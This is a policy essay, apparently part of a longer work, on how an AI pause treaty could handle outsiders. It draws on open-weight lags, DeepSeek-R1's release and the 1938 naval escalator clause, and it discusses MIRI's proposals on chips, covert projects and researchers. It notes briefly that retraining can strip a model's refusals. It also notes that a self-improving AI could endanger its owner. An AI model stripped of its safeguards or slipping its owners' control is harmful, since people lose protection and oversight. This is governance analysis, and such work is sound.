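Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months. Britain's AI Security Institute puts the lag at four to seven months, but only on cyber tasks. Neither estimate covers skill at AI research, the ability that matters most for self-improving AI.

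If a pause held the frontier at a fixed level and open-weight developers outside the pause kept up their pace, they would reach that level in month 4 and be eight months' progress beyond it by month 12.

Open-weight developers would catch up much more slowly if they depended on copying the leaders. If they depended on them as much as the follower does in Gan's simple formula, a four-month lag would take about eight months to close, and a seven-month lag would take 14. After catching up, they would have only their own research to rely on and would advance at about a fifth of their earlier pace. Starting from a four-month lag, they would be less than one month's progress beyond the leaders' paused level in month 12. Nobody has measured how much open-weight developers rely on the leaders, so participants can't determine from the lag alone how long a pause is safe.

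Many of the strongest open-weight models, including DeepSeek's, come from Chinese companies, which a US–China pause would bind. Outsiders would then start further behind, but they could still use everything already published. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can already download, each took several times as much computing to train as the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would allow for a training run.

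### DeepSeek-R1 and the permanence of a release

R1 was a rival's advance that alarmed American companies, but its release also gave them, along with universities and small companies everywhere, a strong reasoning model to run, study and build on. Governments could test the model themselves instead of relying on rumours.

An open-weight release gives a government in a pause less reason to restart than a secret advance of the same size would, because the government can use the new model too. The developer may still have better models that it has not published. The release also gives the government more reason to prepare for misuse than a secret advance would, since criminals get the model on the same day.

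DeepSeek could remove R1 from its website, but it could not delete copies that other people held, force those people to install a safer version, or see what they did with the model. Within a month of the release, the American company Perplexity published a retrained version that answered political questions the original avoided. Similar retraining can remove a model's refusals to help with hacking or weapons.

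A published model can also become more capable. The extra training that turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1 cost about 5 percent as much as V3's final run. An outsider who starts from published weights can also skip the most expensive part. Better software around a model can improve its results without retraining, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores showed. Tests done before a release may therefore understate what people will eventually do with the model.

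An agreement should require tests and joint approval before a participant publishes the weights of any model above a chosen level. A participant cannot take back a dangerous model once it is published, whereas a government can stop laboratories that it restarted by mistake. The requirement would deprive the public of some independent research and competition, so the level should not be lower than the danger requires.

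### The escalator clause in the 1936 naval treaty

In 1938, Britain, France and the United States had to respond to a suspected advance by an outsider. They had signed the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* in London in 1936, after Japan walked out of the conference. Article 4 limited battleships to 35,000 tons and their guns to a calibre of 14 inches.

The 14-inch gun limit would rise automatically to 16 inches if any party to the Washington treaty of 1922 failed to accept it by April 1937. Japan did not accept it, which changed the limit for everyone without Japan building anything. The U.S. State Department told its ambassador in London that the lower limit had not taken effect.

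Article 25, the escalator clause, applied if an outsider authorised, built or acquired a ship that exceeded the treaty's limits. A participant could then depart from those limits as far as its security required, but first it had to tell the others exactly what it planned and why. The participants would consult to keep departures to a minimum. If they had not agreed otherwise within three months of the first notice, each could go ahead.

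### How three governments raised the limit together

Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden told Parliament that by early 1938 there were "persistent and cumulative reports" that Japan was building or planning oversized ships (Hansard, 1938). One member asked about battleships of 43,000 tons. On 5 February the three governments asked Tokyo for explicit assurances that the reports were false, and warned that they would otherwise resume their freedom of action. A week later Japan refused to give information or assurances, or to discuss limits on tonnage and guns (Hansard, 1938), but denied that its silence proved anything.

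Japan might well have refused to answer even if all its ships had been within the limits. A 1936 telegram in the U.S. State Department's records had already reported that the Japanese navy intended to keep its building plans secret. Japanese naval circles said that a weaker navy needed secrecy, according to the Waikato Times' *NAVY STRENGTH* (1938).

The American secretary of state, Cordell Hull (1938), admitted privately on 8 March that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of an oversized ship. He thought Article 26, which covers other changes of circumstances, would be legally safer. But Article 26 frees a participant only from its announced building programme, not from the size limit. Hull then accepted Article 25, and suggested telling the other participants that Japan's refusal left no alternative but to accept the reports. Britain gave similar reasoning in its notice of departure.

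The governments still had to agree on a new limit, but Hull initially wanted none. At talks in London on 12 April, British officials argued that any reasonable limit, even a high one, was better than no limit, according to the American ambassador, Joseph Kennedy. The French feared that without one, European navies would build more and eventually enlarge their smaller ships too. Two days later, Hermann Göring's newspaper hinted that Germany might build 42,000-ton battleships if Britain did, according to the Wairarapa Times-Age article *SIZE OF BATTLESHIPS* (1938).

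In early May Hull agreed to a limit of 45,000 tons, the lowest he would accept, and to keep the 16-inch limit on guns. Britain wanted a lower tonnage. Hull replied that the alternative was complete freedom for each country, though he acknowledged that he had accepted any limit largely because of British arguments.

The three governments signed a protocol on 30 June that raised the limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. The American notice was dated 31 March, so they had used the whole three months. Hansard reports that Britain said it would not exceed 40,000 tons for the time being, and that it signed a similar protocol with Germany the same day. The French foreign minister, Joseph Paul-Boncour, had promised that France would keep to the old limits as long as no other power in continental Europe exceeded them. The Soviet Union had signed a matching protocol with Britain by 6 July, according to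 the Timaru Herald's *NAVAL POLICY* (1938). Italy joined the main protocol in December.

The reports about Japan were right but understated. Japan had begun the battleship *Yamato* in November 1937, three months before the notes to Tokyo, and completed it in 1941 at more than 60,000 tons, with 18.1-inch guns. In October 1942 American naval intelligence still estimated ships of this class at 35,000 tons with 16-inch guns, according to NavWeaps. The governments had reached the right conclusion in 1938, but from rumours and silence, which are unreliable evidence.

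Germany was also cheating. It had accepted the 35,000-ton limit in a 1937 agreement with Britain, but the *Bismarck*, already under construction, would exceed 40,000 tons.

### Would a joint relaxation work for AI?

The escalator clause helped three countries that might each have left the treaty agree on one change instead. Hull had warned that the United States might act alone if the talks dragged on, but after three months the countries settled on a common limit. If the reports had been false, the mistake would have led to bigger and more expensive ships without ending the treaty. It is unclear how long the new limit would have lasted, because war began in Europe 14 months later and Article 24 let countries at war suspend their obligations.

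An AI agreement could include a similar clause. If an outsider exceeded the limit on training runs, the participants would raise their own limit by a fixed amount and keep inspections and all other limits in force. Neither participant would then have to guess how far the other intended to go.

Three months of talks would be too long, however. *Yamato* took four years to build, so the other navies lost little by consulting, but by Gan's figures for month 12, participants would have only about 52 days for their whole response. They should therefore agree on the size of the increase when they sign, and use a consultation of perhaps two weeks only to decide whether the outsider has exceeded the limit.

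A more serious difference is that a more capable AI system might endanger its owner, unlike a larger battleship. Raising the limit therefore makes sense only if participants believe they can control systems at the new level. It could be a reasonable response to an outsider's moderately larger training run, but if the outsider already has self-improving AI, matching it would mean building what the pause was meant to prevent.

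The 1938 limit was also far too low to match *Yamato*. Navies could tolerate this because one large ship would not decide a war and they could build more ships of their own. Participants in an AI pause could tolerate a similar shortfall only if they had other ways to protect themselves from the outsider's system.

A relaxation can also become permanent. The naval treaty provided for a conference in 1941 that might have reduced the size of battleships, but war prevented it. An AI agreement could make each increase in its limits expire after six months, for example, unless participants renewed it with new evidence. An outsider's silence should not be enough to justify an increase, because some country will always refuse to describe its research, and a participant that wants higher limits could use that as a pretext.

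### Persuading outsiders to join

MIRI's team treats wider membership as the best remedy for breakthroughs by outsiders, because countries that join accept the same limits and inspections as everyone else. Under its proposal, new members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial uses, technical assistance and help with the cost of monitoring. Countries that stayed out would lose access to chips and face import bans on their AI services. The United States and China would join early and, because monitoring is expensive for small countries, pay for much of it at first.

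Countries may have less incentive to join as membership grows. A country that stays out still benefits if others avoid building dangerous AI, and its chance of leading becomes more valuable with each competitor that pauses. The last few holdouts could therefore demand large concessions in return for joining.

MIRI's team wants at least as many countries to join the agreement as have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can deal with countries that defy such rules. These examples are discouraging because neither sanctions on North Korea nor attacks on Iran's nuclear sites settled the problem. If one superintelligence built outside the agreement would be enough to cause a catastrophe, as MIRI believes, then near-universal membership is not enough unless members can also stop the remaining countries.

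### Keeping chips from states and hidden groups

Chip controls look more promising because so few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all of the main processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features. Three companies dominate production of the memory these chips need. MIRI's team argues that if the United States, China and their close allies cooperated, no outside country could realistically produce state-of-the-art chips. Chips that outsiders already own would eventually wear out, but nobody has a good estimate of how long this takes.

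In a separate post on covert projects, the MIRI Technical Governance Team guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. This range is too wide to be reassuring. If the chips were all in one place and ran at 40 percent of peak speed, 10,000 of them could complete a training run the size of R1's in about 12 days. A run a hundred times larger would take 10,000 chips about three years but 500,000 chips just over three weeks.

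A reader of the post asked how the treaty would stop a Latin American drug cartel that bought chips with no remaining legal use and hired researchers who opposed the ban. MIRI's team called the problem non-trivial, but replied that there would still be a legal market for chips because monitored ones could run existing models. It added that governments would pursue smugglers, that few people know how to build frontier AI, and that many of them would face social pressure not to help a cartel.

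The point about the legal market is good, but it would not apply to an agreement that left most chips idle. The argument about social pressure is less convincing, since a cartel needs to recruit only a few people. A cartel would probably have the most trouble hiding its chips, because 10,000 H100s need around 14 megawatts of electricity, including cooling. Hiding them would be hard without help from a government, and participants in the agreement could put pressure on that government. However, a group that adapted an open-weight model instead of training its own would need far fewer chips.

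Better algorithms could also weaken chip controls over time. If they cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year, an outsider with a hundredth of the participants' chips could match what participants could do at the start of the pause after about four years, or about eight if algorithms improved at half that rate. MIRI's team also accepts that outsiders' research could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in chips, but expects this to take many years.

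### Controls on research and researchers

MIRI's proposed treaty would slow outsiders' progress by making it illegal for anyone in a participating country to fund, teach, publish or otherwise assist forbidden research anywhere. Researchers who moved abroad to continue such work would risk arrest. The treaty would also pay former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive for outsiders to hire.

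Controls on people might catch the small-scale research that chip controls miss. In the post on covert projects, one member of the team guesses that if the 500 most important researchers stopped frontier work, algorithms would improve at perhaps a third of their current rate.

This estimate assumes that people still do most of the research. The same post says AI was not yet good enough to drive progress, but Claude has since begun to lead some of Anthropic's research. An outsider with strong research agents would need fewer defectors. The team also has no settled definition of forbidden research, and a vague ban on publishing could stop useful safety work or let a government silence its critics. A narrower rule against publishing methods and weights above an agreed level would be easier to defend, though it would not affect what outsiders discover and publish themselves.

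### A lead in reserve, shared defences and adjustable limits

Participants could keep a lead by sealing their best models and pausing while they are still well ahead of outsiders. This would give them time to respond to an outsider's breakthrough and leave outsiders less to copy. Continuing to advance to preserve the lead would be riskier, because outsiders' progress would then determine how fast participants advanced, even though they had agreed to pause.

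MIRI's team discusses a more limited option, a closely supervised "shadow" project that uses only as many chips as a covert project might have. It would show participants what a hidden rival could have achieved. The team has mixed feelings because the project might itself build something dangerous. Setting a capability level at which the project must stop would reduce the risk, but participants would then learn nothing about what a rival could achieve beyond that level.

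Shared defences are useful even if nobody can stop the outsider. Open-weight models lag the best closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, which gives defenders time to use the closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers can download models with similar abilities. A pause would gradually remove this head start if open-weight developers kept advancing, so participants should begin the repairs on its first day and share them with outsiders. Such defences would help against criminals and many hostile states, but probably not against a superintelligence.

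Finally, participants could adjust their limits as outsiders advance. The 1938 protocol raised a limit to match a rival, but MIRI's treaty is designed mainly to tighten limits. Its technical body could immediately change the limits on training runs, unmonitored clusters and research if waiting would be dangerous. The change would apply for 30 days unless the Executive Council objected. For example, if an outsider published an algorithm that made training four times as efficient, the body could cut the limit on training runs from 10^24 to 2.5 × 10^23 operations. This would keep participants' models about as capable as before but would not slow the outsider.

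After an outsider's breakthrough or an open-weight release, participants may need to lower some limits and raise others. They could tighten limits on small clusters, which more people could now misuse, while allowing a few inspected laboratories to do extra defensive work. An agreement should require both governments to approve any increase in what laboratories may build. It should let the technical body tighten limits temporarily on its own, because a mistaken restriction is usually easier to reverse than a mistaken release.
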